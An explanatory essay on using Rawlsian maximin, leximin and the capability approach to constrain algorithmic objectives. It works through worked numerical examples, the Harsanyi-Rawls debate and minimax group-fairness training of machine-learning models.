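# Rawlsian Maximin and the Capability Approach as Constraints on Algorithmic Objectives

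## What an algorithm maximises, and two ideas for limiting it

Many organisations now use algorithms to help decide who gets care, credit, housing or attention. Such an algorithm searches the possible decisions for the one that maximises or minimises some quantity, called its objective. The objective is usually a total or an average over many people or cases, and it can be high even when some people do very badly.

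Two theories from political philosophy are relevant to this problem. The philosopher John Rawls held that economic inequalities are just only if they do as much as possible for those who have least. Maximin, the rule usually used to represent this view, ranks options by how the worst-off person or group fares. The capability approach, begun by the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen and developed by the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, assesses how well people are doing by what they are actually able to do and be.

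### Why the objective is usually an average

Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023), in *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments*, break an optimisation problem into its parts. Decision variables are what the decision-maker can set, such as bus routes or the size of a fine. The objective scores each setting. Constraints rule some settings out, and those that remain form the feasible set. Every part involves value judgments, but they are most visible in the objective, because somebody has to decide which goals go into the formula and how much each one weighs.

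In machine learning the standard objective is an average. A loss function assigns a numerical penalty to each case the model handles, and training looks for the model $h$ with the lowest mean loss over the $n$ training examples $z_1, \dots, z_n$:

$$\min_h \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(h; z_i)$$

The reasons for using the average are mostly practical. Holland and Tanabe (2021), in *Learning criteria going beyond the usual risk*, call it intuitive, convenient to analyse and easy to implement. It also has a statistical justification. If the training examples are independent draws from the same source as future cases, and there are enough of them, a model that does well on average in training will probably do well on average later.

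Minimising the mean loss doesn't guarantee anything else about how the losses are distributed. If 95 of every 100 cases come from one group, a model can get all five of the remaining cases wrong and still have an error rate of 5%.

Adding things up has the same effect in ranking systems. *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026), from the trade news site PPC Land, covered the January 2026 release by the social network X of the code behind its "For You" feed. According to X's documentation, a model predicts the probabilities that a user will engage with a post, and the post's final score is a weighted combination of these predictions. The combination is over engagements rather than people, but enough of one thing still makes up for a lack of another.

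When an algorithm maximises the sum of people's outcomes, a large gain to some can make up for a loss to others. Suppose an agency must choose among three policies that affect three groups of equal size, and it scores how each group would fare on an agreed scale from 0 to 100. Policy A gives the groups 90, 80 and 40. Policy B gives them 70, 65 and 55. Policy C gives all three 55. The totals are 210, 190 and 165, so an algorithm that maximises the total chooses A and leaves one group at 40. Maximising the average gives the same choice, since the number of people is fixed.

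### Constraints, and penalties that pass for them

One remedy is to replace the objective. Another is to keep it and add a constraint, for example that no group may score below 50. Policy A then drops out, whatever its total, and B is the best of what remains. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, a paper on how deep learning handles such requirements, write the general problem as

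$$\min_x f(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad g(x) \le \epsilon$$

where $f$ is the objective, $g$ measures whatever the requirement concerns, and $\epsilon$ is the level it may not exceed. A solution that breaks the requirement is inadmissible however well it scores on $f$.

Engineers often replace a constraint with a penalty by adding the requirement to the objective with a fixed weight and minimising $f(x) + c\,g(x)$. This looks similar but can change which policy wins. If the agency loses $c$ points for every point by which a group falls short of 50, A scores $210 - 10c$ and B scores 190, so A still wins when $c$ is below 2. When $c$ is 3, B beats A, but a policy that gives the groups 100, 95 and 40 would beat B by 15, because its total of 235 falls only to 205 after the 30-point penalty. A large enough gain elsewhere can therefore outweigh the penalty for leaving a group behind, whereas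 a constraint would rule the policy out however large its total.

Sometimes no penalty weight gives the same solution as a constraint. Ramirez and colleagues give the example of minimising $\cos x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$ while keeping $\sin x$ at or below some level $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1. The solution is $x = \arcsin \epsilon$, which lies inside the interval. Replacing the constraint with a penalty of weight $c$ means minimising $\cos x + c \sin x$, which always has its minimum at one of the ends. If $c$ is below 1, the minimum is at $x = \pi/2$, which violates the constraint. If $c$ is above 1, the minimum is at $x = 0$, which satisfies the constraint but makes $\cos x$ larger than necessary.

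They also trained a classifier that had to give one class an average predicted probability of at least 70%. None of the 20 penalty weights they tried, which spanned six orders of magnitude, hit the target. They compared this with a Lagrangian method, which raises the weight on a requirement while the model violates it and lowers the weight when the model more than meets it. That method hit the target for 15 of 20 settings and reached 84% accuracy, against 74% for the penalty that came closest. The task is small, and they concede that a finer search might well have found a penalty that worked. The experiment is therefore better evidence that penalties are hard to tune than that they must fail.

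Their point about accountability probably matters more for questions of justice. An outsider can check and contest a stated level. Lowering a penalty weight relaxes the requirement just as surely as lowering that level would, but it passes for routine tuning.

Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that penalties are appropriate for quantities that are only preferences or have no natural threshold, since a strict limit would be more precise than the problem warrants. A model that satisfies a constraint on its training data may still violate it on new cases, though a penalty offers no better protection.

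Laufer and colleagues identify a different weakness. A constraint does not rank the options that satisfy it, so solutions tend to sit right on its boundary. A profit-maximising developer who must include a minimum number of rent-stabilised flats will build only that minimum. Laufer and colleagues also compare two ways for a city to run its transport. Private operators can maximise profit subject to a required level of access for poor neighbourhoods, or a public agency can maximise access subject to a budget. Both arrangements encode the same two values but can produce vastly different bus services. It therefore matters a great deal whether the interests of the worst off go into the objective or into a constraint, and maximin and the capability approach tend to enter at different points.

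### What to count, and how to share it

Every principle for distributing something needs what Lundgard (2020), in *Measuring Justice in Machine Learning*, calls a measure and a rule. The measure is the type of benefit or burden at issue, and the rule is how it should be distributed. He takes the distinction from the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's chapter *Justifying the capabilities approach to justice* (2010). Machine-learning papers tend to combine the two under the name "fairness metric". For instance, "equal predictive accuracy" has accuracy as its measure and equality as its rule, and a critic might accept either one and reject the other. In the example of the three policies, the scores are the measure, but the example doesn't specify what they represent.

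Rawls has mainly contributed a rule to the design of algorithms, while the capability approach mainly supplies a measure. Robeyns insists in *The Capability Approach* (2011) that the approach specifies only what to compare between people, so philosophers are mistaken to treat it as a theory of equality or a complete theory of justice. It needs a rule from elsewhere, and the usual candidates are equality, priority to the worst off, and sufficiency, meaning a minimum that everyone should reach. Nussbaum and Anderson both choose sufficiency, so people often read the whole approach as a theory of minimums, though Crooked Timber's *capabilitarian justice and meta-theoretical concerns* (2014) notes that the measure is compatible with several rules.

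The two ideas can conflict over how to measure how well off people are, because Rawls has his own measure. They can also be combined by applying his rule to capabilities and asking which policy leaves the least capable group as capable as possible.

The combination creates a problem, though, because maximin requires knowing who is worst off. Lundgard quotes Nussbaum's view that this becomes unclear when the measure has several unlike dimensions, which puts the argument for Rawls's rule in jeopardy. Thomas Pogge, who defends Rawls, agrees that the rule requires a complete ranking. If one group has worse health and another has worse schooling, there is no minimum to raise until somebody decides how to weigh health against schooling. A capability floor, a threshold below which no one may fall, avoids this problem because each capability can have its own threshold.

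### Rawls's principles in their order

Rawls set out his theory in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and revised it for the rest of his life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls* gives the final version, which has two principles, the second of them in two parts. In order of priority they require:

1. **Equal basic liberties.** Everyone has the same claim to a full set of basic liberties, among them the vote, free speech, liberty of conscience and the protection of the rule of law.
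2. **Fair equality of opportunity.** Offices and positions are open to all, and people with the same talent and the same willingness to use it have the same prospects, whatever class they were born into.
3. **The difference principle.** Social and economic inequalities must be "to the greatest benefit of the least-advantaged members of society".

Rawls wrote these principles for the basic structure, a society's main institutions taken together, and defended them as what people would agree to if they did not know their own place in that society. The principles are strictly ordered, so no increase in wealth, even for the poorest, justifies a cut in basic liberties. Gilabert (2015), in *The two principles of justice (in justice as fairness)*, notes that this ban on trade-offs holds only under reasonably favourable conditions, and that Rawls allowed that a still earlier principle might come before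 the others. That principle would give Rawls's theory something like a floor too, by requiring society to meet people's basic needs at least as far as is necessary for them to understand and use their liberties.

In optimisation terms, liberty and opportunity are constraints, and the difference principle is the objective applied to the arrangements that satisfy them. Shenoy and Martin (1983), in *Two interpretations of the difference principle in Rawls's theory of justice*, formalise it this way. They first exclude every arrangement that fails on liberty or opportunity, and only then maximise. Someone who programs the difference principle alone leaves out the earlier steps, which is one of Lundgard's complaints about its use in machine learning.

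Rawls's measure is a list of primary goods, things that citizens need whatever their plans in life:

- basic rights and liberties;
- freedom to move about and to choose one's work;
- the powers that come with public office and other responsible posts;
- income and wealth;
- the social bases of self-respect, meaning the recognition from institutions that gives people a sense of their own worth.

Gilabert assigns the first two items to the liberty principle, offices to fair opportunity, and income and wealth to the difference principle, while self-respect depends on all the principles working together. So maximin, in its original setting, mostly concerns income and wealth.

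### Functionings, capabilities and conversion

The capability approach starts from functionings, which are things a person does or is, such as being well nourished, voting, or caring for a child. A capability is the real freedom to achieve a functioning, whether or not the person uses that freedom. Robeyns's test is that a person has the capability if she would achieve the functioning when she chose it. Someone who is fasting and someone who is starving may be in the same nutritional state, but only the person fasting could eat.

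Real freedom also differs from formal permission. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) describes a citizen who has every legal right to vote but lacks the capability, because she lives 200 kilometres from the polling station and has no transport.

A conversion factor is a feature of people or their surroundings that determines how much capability they get from a resource. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* gives Sen's example of a bicycle, which provides transport for most people but none for a person without legs. Conversion factors can be personal, like an impairment, social, like a norm about what women may do, or environmental, like malaria or bad roads. They are Sen's main reason for thinking that primary goods are the wrong thing to count.

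### Four rules in symbols

Let $X$ be the set of feasible policies, and let $u_i(x)$ be the level that person or group $i$ reaches under policy $x$, on whatever measure is in use. The utilitarian sum selects the policy with the largest total:

$$\max_{x \in X} \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i(x)$$

Maximin selects the policy whose lowest level is highest:

$$\max_{x \in X} \; \min_{i} \; u_i(x)$$

Machine learning usually measures errors rather than benefits, so maximin becomes minimax loss, which makes the largest group loss as small as possible.

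Leximin refines maximin by breaking its ties. Let $u_{(1)}(x) \le u_{(2)}(x) \le \dots \le u_{(n)}(x)$ be the levels under policy $x$, listed from lowest to highest. Policy $x$ beats policy $y$ if $u_{(k)}(x) > u_{(k)}(y)$ at the first position $k$ where the two lists differ. Rawls stated this version and called it the lexical difference principle, which maximises the welfare of the worst off, then, if that leaves a tie, of the second worst off, and so on up to the best off.

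Equality has many definitions. Shenoy and Martin use the smallest gap between top and bottom:

$$\min_{x \in X} \; \left[ \max_i u_i(x) - \min_i u_i(x) \right]$$

Applied to the three policies, the rules disagree.

| Policy | Scores | Sum | Lowest score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90, 80, 40 | 210 | 40 | 50 |
| B | 70, 65, 55 | 190 | 55 | 15 |
| C | 55, 55, 55 | 165 | 55 | 0 |

Maximising the sum selects A. Maximin rejects A but ranks B and C equally, since the lowest score in both is 55. Leximin breaks the tie by comparing the second-lowest scores, 65 in B and 55 in C, and selects B. Strict equality selects C, although two groups score lower in C than in B and none scores higher.

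Maximin permits inequality and can favour a wider gap over a narrower one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares four imaginary economies by the average incomes of their bottom, middle and top groups. The first pays everybody 10,000; the second pays 12,000, 30,000 and 80,000; the third pays 30,000, 90,000 and 150,000; and the fourth pays 20,000, 100,000 and 500,000. The difference principle selects the third because its bottom group has the highest income, even though the gap between bottom and top is 120,000, compared with 68,000 in the second and zero in the first. It rules out the fourth, the richest overall, because the top group's extra income comes with a lower income at the bottom.

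Equality returns as a second step. An arrangement is efficient if no one can gain without someone else losing. Shenoy and Martin prove that in a society of two groups the difference principle always selects the most equal of the efficient arrangements. With three or more groups, their proof also needs the assumption that whenever gains at the top raise the bottom, they raise everyone in between. Rawls called this chain connection. Policy C is not efficient, because moving to B benefits two groups and leaves the third no worse off. Of the two efficient policies, B has the smaller gap.

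A floor behaves differently from all four rules. With a floor of 50, maximising the total selects B, as leximin does. A floor of 40 changes nothing, so A is selected again, and no policy meets a floor of 60. Whoever sets the floor therefore has to know roughly what is achievable, whereas maximin always returns the best available minimum, however low that is.

Maximin can require large losses for better-off groups to secure a small gain for the worst-off group. If one option gives three groups 100, 100 and 55 points and another gives each group 56, maximin and leximin both select the second, even though the worst-off group gains only one point and the other two lose 88 between them.

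## The case for putting the worst off first

Anyone who defends maximin has to explain why one extra point for the worst-off group should outweigh a loss of 88 points to everyone else. Rawls knew his principle could have such results. He defended it first with a thought experiment about a fair agreement, and later with arguments about what people can reasonably ask of one another.

### The original position

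Rawls called the thought experiment the original position. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* describes free and equal people who must agree on the basic terms of cooperation for their society and then live under them permanently. They choose from a list of the main conceptions of justice, including utilitarian ones. Each wants to do well personally, but a "veil of ignorance" hides everything that would let them favour themselves, such as their class, sex, talents, religion and idea of a good life. They do know general facts about economics, psychology and the other sciences. Rawls argued that if the situation is fair, the principles people choose in it are fair too. The meeting is hypothetical, and its purpose is to work out what follows from convictions people already have, such as that nobody deserves better terms because of their birth.

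Behind the veil, people face a choice with unknown odds. One rule for such choices is maximin applied to one's own prospects: pick the option whose worst outcome is best. Someone who reasons like this judges every society by its worst-off position, since that position might turn out to be theirs, and so chooses the difference principle. Rawls agreed that the rule is usually a bad guide. In *A Theory of Justice* he argued that it becomes reasonable when a choice has three features:

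- The chooser has no good basis for estimating probabilities.
- The chooser has little to gain above the minimum that maximin secures.
- The other options could lead to outcomes that the chooser could hardly accept.

Rawls thought the original position meets all three conditions for using maximin. The veil of ignorance hides the odds, and his principles already secure equal liberties and an adequate share of resources, so there is little reason to gamble for more. Utilitarianism could leave some people with an unacceptably low level of liberty or wealth, according to lecture notes from Pomona College.

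Not knowing the probabilities isn't enough to justify choosing maximin. *The Harsanyi-Rawls Debate* (2021) lists four standard rules for choosing without probabilities, and they can lead to different choices. For example, someone might have to choose among the three earlier policies without knowing which group they will belong to. Policy A gives three equal groups 90, 80 and 40, policy B gives them 70, 65 and 55, and policy C gives each group 55.

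| Rule | How it works | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Insufficient reason | Treat every possibility as equally likely | A, with an average of 70 |
| Minimax regret | Minimise the largest shortfall from what one could have had | A, with a largest shortfall of 15 |
| Hurwicz criterion | Weigh the best outcome against the worst | A, if the best outcome gets a weight above 3/7 |
| Maximin | Look only at the worst outcome | B or C |

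The argument must therefore rest mostly on the other two features, which Rawls mainly relied on in his later writing. In this example, the most important question is whether life at 40 is tolerable.

### Harsanyi's objection and Rawls's reply

In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), the economist John Harsanyi accepted the thought experiment but rejected maximin. He imagined a New Yorker with two job offers, a tedious, badly paid one in New York and an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight the next day. The worst outcome of taking the Chicago job is death in a plane crash, so maximin forbids taking it, however unlikely a crash is, and would also forbid anyone from ever crossing a street.

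Harsanyi had used his own version of the original position since the 1950s. In it, the chooser assumes an equal chance of being each of the $n$ members of society and maximises expected utility:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{n}\,u_i(x)$$

This quantity is simply the average utility of society $x$, so self-interest behind this veil leads to utilitarianism.

Rawls objected that no fact about the world supports equal odds. Harsanyi replied that people can't avoid probabilities, because their choices imply them. Someone who takes a bet that pays $100 if a candidate wins, instead of one that pays $100 if the candidate loses, is treating the candidate's chances as at least even. A person who follows maximin behaves as if the worst outcome were almost certain. Suppose someone maximises their expected score and thinks they are equally likely to land in either of the first two groups. They will prefer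 policy B to policy A only if they put their chance of landing in the third group above 54%, though that group contains a third of the population.

Harsanyi also interpreted equal odds morally, as a way of giving everyone's interests the same weight. This interpretation needs no claim about what is likely. But it assumes that equal concern for people means adding up their interests with equal weights, which those who put the worst off first dispute.

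Harsanyi's best-known moral counterexample to the difference principle concerns two patients with pneumonia and enough antibiotic for one. One patient is otherwise healthy and would recover with the drug. The other has terminal cancer and would gain several months. According to Harsanyi, the difference principle requires giving the drug to the cancer patient, who is less fortunate, while both utilitarianism and common sense favor the patient who would benefit more.

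Harsanyi wrote his paper in 1973, and Rawls replied before it appeared in print. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) insisted that the maximin rule for choice under uncertainty and the maximin criterion of distributive equity are "two very different things", and set out to defend the criterion without using the rule. He also denied that the criterion applies to small-scale decisions like a doctor's choice of patient. Harsanyi found this reply inept. He pointed out that a national health service also has to decide whether to favour the patients who can benefit most or those with the least hope, and asked what number of people could possibly mark the point where a different morality starts to apply.

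Harsanyi was right that the number of people can't matter in itself. But Rawls meant his principle only for society's basic structure, and for people's prospects over a whole life, measured mostly in income and wealth. It doesn't cover who should get a dose of antibiotic. Harsanyi's example is a stronger objection to applying maximin directly to a single allocation, as designers of algorithms often do. A triage system built to maximise the prospects of its sickest patient could do what he described.

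### Strains of commitment and reciprocity

One of Rawls's arguments for the criterion itself concerns what he called the strains of commitment. The agreement made in the original position is permanent, so people should accept only terms they could keep whatever position they end up in. Under a utilitarian principle, some people may have to accept worse prospects for their whole lives so that others who already have more can gain still more. Rawls considered this an extreme demand, which people could meet only with unusual sympathy for others. The difference principle also requires a sacrifice, since the better off could have more under other arrangements, but the people who make it still have more than anyone else.

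The argument is strong against a utilitarianism that allows any depth of poverty, but weaker against restricted utility, which Rawls regarded as the strongest rival to the difference principle. Restricted utility maximises average utility, subject to the basic liberties, fair opportunity and a guaranteed social minimum. A decent minimum relieves much of the strain and removes the outcomes that made gambling unreasonable. In *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, the philosopher Michael Otsuka (2025) concludes that none of the three features justifies using maximin in this comparison. Concerns about risk and strain seem to support a guaranteed minimum at least as well as they support maximin.

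Rawls's final defence of the difference principle, in *Justice as Fairness: A Restatement* (2001), relied mainly on reciprocity, measured from an equal division. Suppose society consists of two equally large groups, and very high taxes leave everyone with $20,000. As taxes fall, people train and work more, and both groups gain until the lower group has $50,000 and the upper group $75,000. Further tax cuts benefit the upper group at the lower group's expense. Under the principle of restricted utility, these cuts would continue until the lower group has $40,000 and the upper group $100,000. Rawls held that reciprocity requires society to stop cutting taxes where the two groups' interests begin to conflict.

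Otsuka points out that the argument depends on its route, since it reaches the difference principle's point first only by lowering taxes in small steps from a high level. Equal division may be a fair benchmark, but that doesn't settle which path to take from it. Both groups also gain if society moves directly from $20,000 each to $40,000 and $100,000. If that becomes the new benchmark, going back to $50,000 and $75,000 takes $25,000 from each member of the upper group. Mutual advantage therefore doesn't favour either point. If people behind the veil assume an equal chance of belonging to either group, they will even prefer restricted utility, because its average is $70,000 and the difference principle's is $62,500. This objection looks decisive against Rawls's version of the argument.

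Otsuka replaces it with a different idea of reciprocity, which requires that an arrangement be justifiable to each person separately. An arrangement that leaves members of the lower group with $40,000 is hard to justify to them by pointing to the gains of people who would otherwise have had $75,000, which is already more than the lower group gets under either arrangement.

He uses a case from the philosopher Thomas Nagel to show how this differs from reasoning behind a veil. A family with a healthy child and a disabled child can move to the city, where the children's well-being would be 20 and 10, or to a suburb, where it would be 25 and 6. The suburb has the higher total, but the disabled child has the stronger claim because that child is worse off in both places. If the family had only one child, equally likely to turn out healthy or disabled, the suburb would be the better choice, because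 the child's expected well-being would be higher there (15.5 against 15) and no other child would have a competing claim. Reasoning behind a veil with equal odds treats the two-child family as if it had only one child, and so ignores the fact that the person who gains and the person who loses are different people.

Justifying an arrangement to particular people is complicated because different people may be worst off under different arrangements. In Otsuka's example, the difference principle leads to an economy that specialises in information technology, where people with manual skills earn $50,000 and people with mathematical skills earn $75,000. Restricted utility leads to an industrial economy, where the manually skilled earn $100,000 and the mathematically skilled earn $40,000. The manually skilled can complain that they earn $50,000 less under the difference principle. The mathematically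 skilled would lose only $35,000 under restricted utility, but they would then be poorer than the manually skilled are in the technology economy, and further behind their fellow citizens. The same can happen in machine learning when two models each perform worst on the group for which the other performs best.

On balance, Otsuka finds the complaints against restricted utility stronger, though he concedes that other figures could reverse the result. In his view, the fundamental principle is to minimise the largest complaint, and the difference principle follows from it only under suitable economic conditions. This gives the worst off strong but not absolute priority. For instance, the principle probably would not favour 56 points for everyone over 100, 100 and 55, because two groups would each lose 44 points so that a third could gain one.

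### Whether people behind the veil would choose it

In *The Difference Principle Would Not Be Chosen behind the Veil of Ignorance*, Johan Gustafsson (2018) grants Rawls that people behind the veil cannot assign probabilities to who they are. But he argues that they may still reason about ordinary risks a society might face, since principles of justice have to cover those too.

In his central example, Alice and Bob can choose a safe arrangement that gives them 4 each, or a gamble in which a coin toss gives one of them 9 and the other 1. Rawls's version of the difference principle maximises the lowest expectation, so it selects the gamble, from which each expects 5. After the toss, society can switch to an arrangement that gives them 3 each. The principle now requires the switch, because 3 is better than 1, and both end up with less than the safe 4. If they foresee this and choose the safe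 arrangement from the start, they get 4, which is still less than the 5 they could expect from sticking with the gamble. Alice and Bob can therefore both see in advance that a different principle would serve them better.

A society could avoid the problem by making a plan and keeping to it. Gustafsson objects that this requires a privileged starting date from which to calculate expectations, and that the original position can't supply one, because Rawls wanted it to yield the same principles whenever anyone enters it.

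Motchoulski and Smolenski (2019), in *Principles of Collective Choice and Constraints of Fairness*, reply that the examples beg the question in favour of utilitarianism by assuming that what is rational for an individual is also rational for a group. They add that the original position puts impartiality before rationality by design. Chung (2021), in *On Choosing the Difference Principle Behind the Veil of Ignorance*, also argues that the examples don't establish the conclusion. The arithmetic is sound, and any system that reapplies maximin at each update could fall into the same pattern. The remaining dispute is over whether the person left with 1 may object after the toss, which the example can't settle.

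The older argument about odds also continues. In *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, Weithman (2025) notes that the philosopher Lara Buchak's defence of her recent theory, Weight-Ranked Utilitarianism, depends on a version of Harsanyi's equal-chance assumption.

These debates leave a case for a guaranteed minimum, based on risk and the strains of commitment, and a case for strong priority to the worst off, based on what people can justify to one another. Neither supports going as far as maximin, but another argument does, without relying on the veil of ignorance.

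### The axioms behind leximin

In the 1970s economists including Sen and Peter Hammond took a different approach. They wrote down conditions that a ranking of social outcomes should meet and worked out which rules meet them. Suppose that a ranking is complete and consistent, and depends only on how well off people are. Three further conditions then lead to leximin:

- **Anonymity.** Swapping which person has which level makes no difference.
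- **Pareto.** An outcome that is better for someone and worse for nobody ranks higher.
- **Hammond's equity axiom.** Suppose two outcomes differ only for two people, and the same one is worse off in both. The outcome that is better for the worse-off person and worse for the other ranks at least as high.

In symbols, the equity axiom says that outcome $u$ ranks at least as high as outcome $v$ whenever

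$$v_i < u_i < u_j < v_j$$

and everyone other than $i$ and $j$ has the same level in both. Leximin is the only rule that meets all these conditions.

A short derivation shows how they force the choice of 56 for everyone over 55, 100 and 100:

1. Start from 55, 100 and 100.
2. By the equity axiom, 55.2, 55.8 and 100 is at least as good, since only the first two levels have changed and they have moved closer together.
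3. By the same axiom, 55.4, 55.8 and 55.8 is at least as good again.
4. By the Pareto condition, 56, 56 and 56 is better still.

Everything controversial about the result is already in the second step, which allows one person to lose 44.2 so that another can gain 0.2. The equity axiom sets no limit on how much the better-off person may lose, though it sounds mild because it concerns only two people and keeps them in the same order. Anyone who objects to absolute priority can object to the axiom for the same reason, so the theorem makes the commitment precise but gives little independent reason to accept it.

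Leximin and a utilitarian sum differ in practice in the information they require. Leximin requires levels that are comparable between people, because it depends on who is worse off than whom, but not by how much. A sum requires comparable differences, because it weighs the size of one person's gain against the size of another's loss. Suppose someone relabels the scores of the three policies, keeping them in order, so that 40 becomes 10, 55 becomes 50, 65 becomes 60, 70 becomes 65, 80 becomes 70 and 90 becomes 75. Leximin still selects B, but the sum switches from A to B, because A's total is now 155 and B's is 175.

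On the other hand, ranking policies by their total score doesn't require comparable levels across groups. If the third group's scores were all 30 points too low, correcting them would raise every policy's total by 30 and leave the ranking unchanged. Maximin would switch to A, because A's lowest score would now be 70, compared with 65 in B and 55 in C.

Even Harsanyi thought that maximin could be a useful approximation in the economics of taxation, partly because it depends less on detailed comparisons of utility. This advantage also applies to algorithms, but it is limited. Error rates can be compared directly, but if one group suffers more from each mistake, the group with the highest error rate may not be the worst off.

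### Testing the three features against decisions about algorithms

Some decisions about AI resemble the choice Rawls described. Countries negotiating an international convention on AI, or writing general legislation, can't reliably estimate how the technology will develop, and some possible outcomes are grave and hard to reverse. But the benefits of AI could be very large, so it is less clear that these countries have little to gain above a secure minimum. The argument for maximin therefore applies only in part, even to these decisions.

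Most design decisions have few or none of the features that favor maximin. The team behind a film recommender can measure how often people dislike its suggestions and change the system the following week, and a bad suggestion wastes an evening at most. Strict caution would make the recommender worse, since it would only suggest films much like those a person already enjoys. Similarly, a betting adviser that followed maximin would always advise against betting. When a system makes many small decisions, as a robot vacuum does in telling dirt from other objects, mistakes average out and the best average result is a sensible aim.

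Medical, judicial and driving systems are harder to classify. Their designers usually have evidence about probabilities, but some errors are intolerable for the people who suffer them. That is a reason to give bad outcomes extra weight, though maximin is only the most extreme way to do so. Whether a decision is reversible also depends on whose position we consider. A hospital can change a diagnostic model's threshold next month, but that may be too late for a patient already sent home because of the model's result.

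Decisions about error rates raise a further problem, because they depend on the probabilities that the veil of ignorance hides. Suppose a model that screens 1,000 patients for a dangerous infection has two settings. One misses a single infected patient and raises 200 false alarms, while the other misses 50 and raises 10. Someone who knows what could happen to them, but not how likely it is, can't tell these settings apart, since either could miss their infection or alarm them needlessly. Hardly anyone would choose a threshold the way maximin does. If a missed infection is the worst outcome, maximin ranks the two settings equally and ranks a model that flags everybody above both, no matter how much harm or expense the unnecessary treatment causes.

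The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock proposed a thinner veil than Rawls's, often called the veil of uncertainty. People behind it may know how likely outcomes are but can't predict their own position across a long series of later decisions. Rawls also restored knowledge in stages, as people move from choosing principles to writing a constitution, passing laws and deciding particular cases. A designer could therefore keep the veil of ignorance for broad questions of governance and use the veil of uncertainty for thresholds and error rates, or use the veil of uncertainty for both.

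Once people know the probabilities, however, the first of Rawls's reasons for maximin no longer applies, and Harsanyi's argument for the average becomes harder to reject. The case for the worst-off group then rests mainly on whether the system's designers can justify its errors to each group, as in Otsuka's version of reciprocity. The rule that best fits this idea uses probabilities to average the losses within each group, then applies minimax loss to these averages. Averaging within groups means that the people a system happens to fail, such as policyholders whose valid claims an insurer refuses, don't automatically count as a group of their own. This matches the version of the difference principle that Rawls favoured, which is based on the lowest expectation.

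## Training a model for its worst-served group

A computer can optimise minimax loss directly if the training data record which group each case belongs to. Without such labels, the training method also has to work out who the worst off are. Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020), in *Minimax Group Fairness*, write $\epsilon_k(h)$ for the average loss of model $h$ on group $k$ and look for the model that solves

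$$\min_h \; \max_{1 \le k \le K} \; \epsilon_k(h)$$

The groups may overlap, so a designer can protect groups defined by race, by gender and by both together. The finished model doesn't need group membership as an input, which matters in areas like credit and insurance, where using it can be illegal.

Suppose a model has a single setting $t$ between 0 and 1. Group 1 makes up 90% of the data and has a loss of $t^2$, so it does best at $t = 0$. Group 2 makes up the other 10% and has a loss of $(1-t)^2$, so it does best at $t = 1$. Ordinary training minimises the mean loss:

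$$0.9\,t^2 + 0.1\,(1-t)^2$$

The mean loss is lowest at $t = 0.1$, where group 1 has a loss of 0.01 and group 2 has a loss of 0.81. The largest group loss is lowest at $t = 0.5$, where both groups have a loss of 0.25. Moving from the first setting to the second raises the mean loss from 0.09 to 0.25.

### A game against an adversary

When a model has only one setting, plotting the two groups' loss curves is enough to find the minimax solution. For a model with millions of parameters, the usual method treats the problem as a game. A learner chooses the model to minimize a weighted sum of the group losses, and an adversary chooses the weights to maximize that sum. If the adversary moves second, it puts all the weight on the group with the largest loss, so the learner should make that loss as small as possible.

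In *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning*, Cousins (2023) uses a metaphor to describe Rawls's original position. A "Dæmon" creates a world, and an "Angel" then decides which of its inhabitants the Dæmon will become. The Angel always picks the worst-off inhabitant, so the Dæmon should make the worst life as good as possible. Cousins also shows that weaker Angels lead to milder rules. For example, if the Angel has to choose by a fair lottery, the Dæmon maximises average utility, as Harsanyi's chooser does.

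In the two-group example, suppose the adversary gives group 2 a weight of $q$ and group 1 a weight of $1-q$. The learner's best reply is $t = q$, and the weighted loss is then $q(1-q)$. The adversary maximizes this loss by choosing $q = 0.5$, which again gives $t = 0.5$ and a loss of 0.25 for each group.

Diana and colleagues' algorithm finds such a solution by playing the game repeatedly:

1. Give each group a starting weight $\lambda_k$ equal to its share of the data.
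2. Train a model $h_t$ that minimises the weighted loss $\sum_k \lambda_k\,\epsilon_k(h)$.
3. Measure each group's loss under this model and multiply the group's weight by $\exp(\eta_t\,\epsilon_k(h_t))$, where $\eta_t$ is a step size.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for $T$ rounds, saving every model.
5. To make a prediction, draw one of the saved models at random.

With a step size of 1, the first model in the example is the ordinary one, with $t = 0.1$. Group 2's loss of 0.81 multiplies its weight by 2.25, while group 1's weight grows by only 1%. Group 2's share of the total weight therefore rises from 0.10 to 0.20, so the second model has $t = 0.20$. The next three models have $t = 0.31$, $0.40$ and $0.45$, and $t$ approaches 0.5 in later models.

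Diana and colleagues prove that if losses lie between 0 and 1, $\ln K / (2\epsilon^2)$ rounds are enough to bring the worst group's loss within $\epsilon$ of the best possible value. For two groups and an $\epsilon$ of 0.01, that is about 3,470 rounds, each of which involves training a model. The proof also assumes that the learner finds the best model every time, which is realistic for linear regression but not for most classifiers. For those, Diana and colleagues call the method "a principled heuristic". The guarantee applies to the random draw in step 5, so two people with identical records can get different predictions.

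The size of the smallest group mostly determines how well the result carries over to new cases. In an experiment on hourly bike rentals in Seoul, where the groups were the four seasons, losses on new data nearly matched those in training. But each season had roughly 2,000 hours of data, and the groups that designers most want to protect are often much smaller.

### When one group is harder to predict

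Now suppose that group 2's outcomes are partly random, which adds 1 to its loss whatever the model does. Its loss becomes $1 + (1-t)^2$, which is at least 1, while group 1's loss is at most 1. Minimax therefore minimizes group 2's loss alone, which moves $t$ to 1.

| Setting $t$ | Group 1 loss | Group 2 loss | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 1.81 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.35 |
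| 0.9 | 0.81 | 1.01 | 0.83 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The last step, from 0.9 to 1, benefits group 2 by only 0.01 and harms group 1 by 0.19. Group 1 is also nine times as large, so the total harm is 171 times the total benefit. Someone who accepts the equity axiom behind leximin has to accept even this step.

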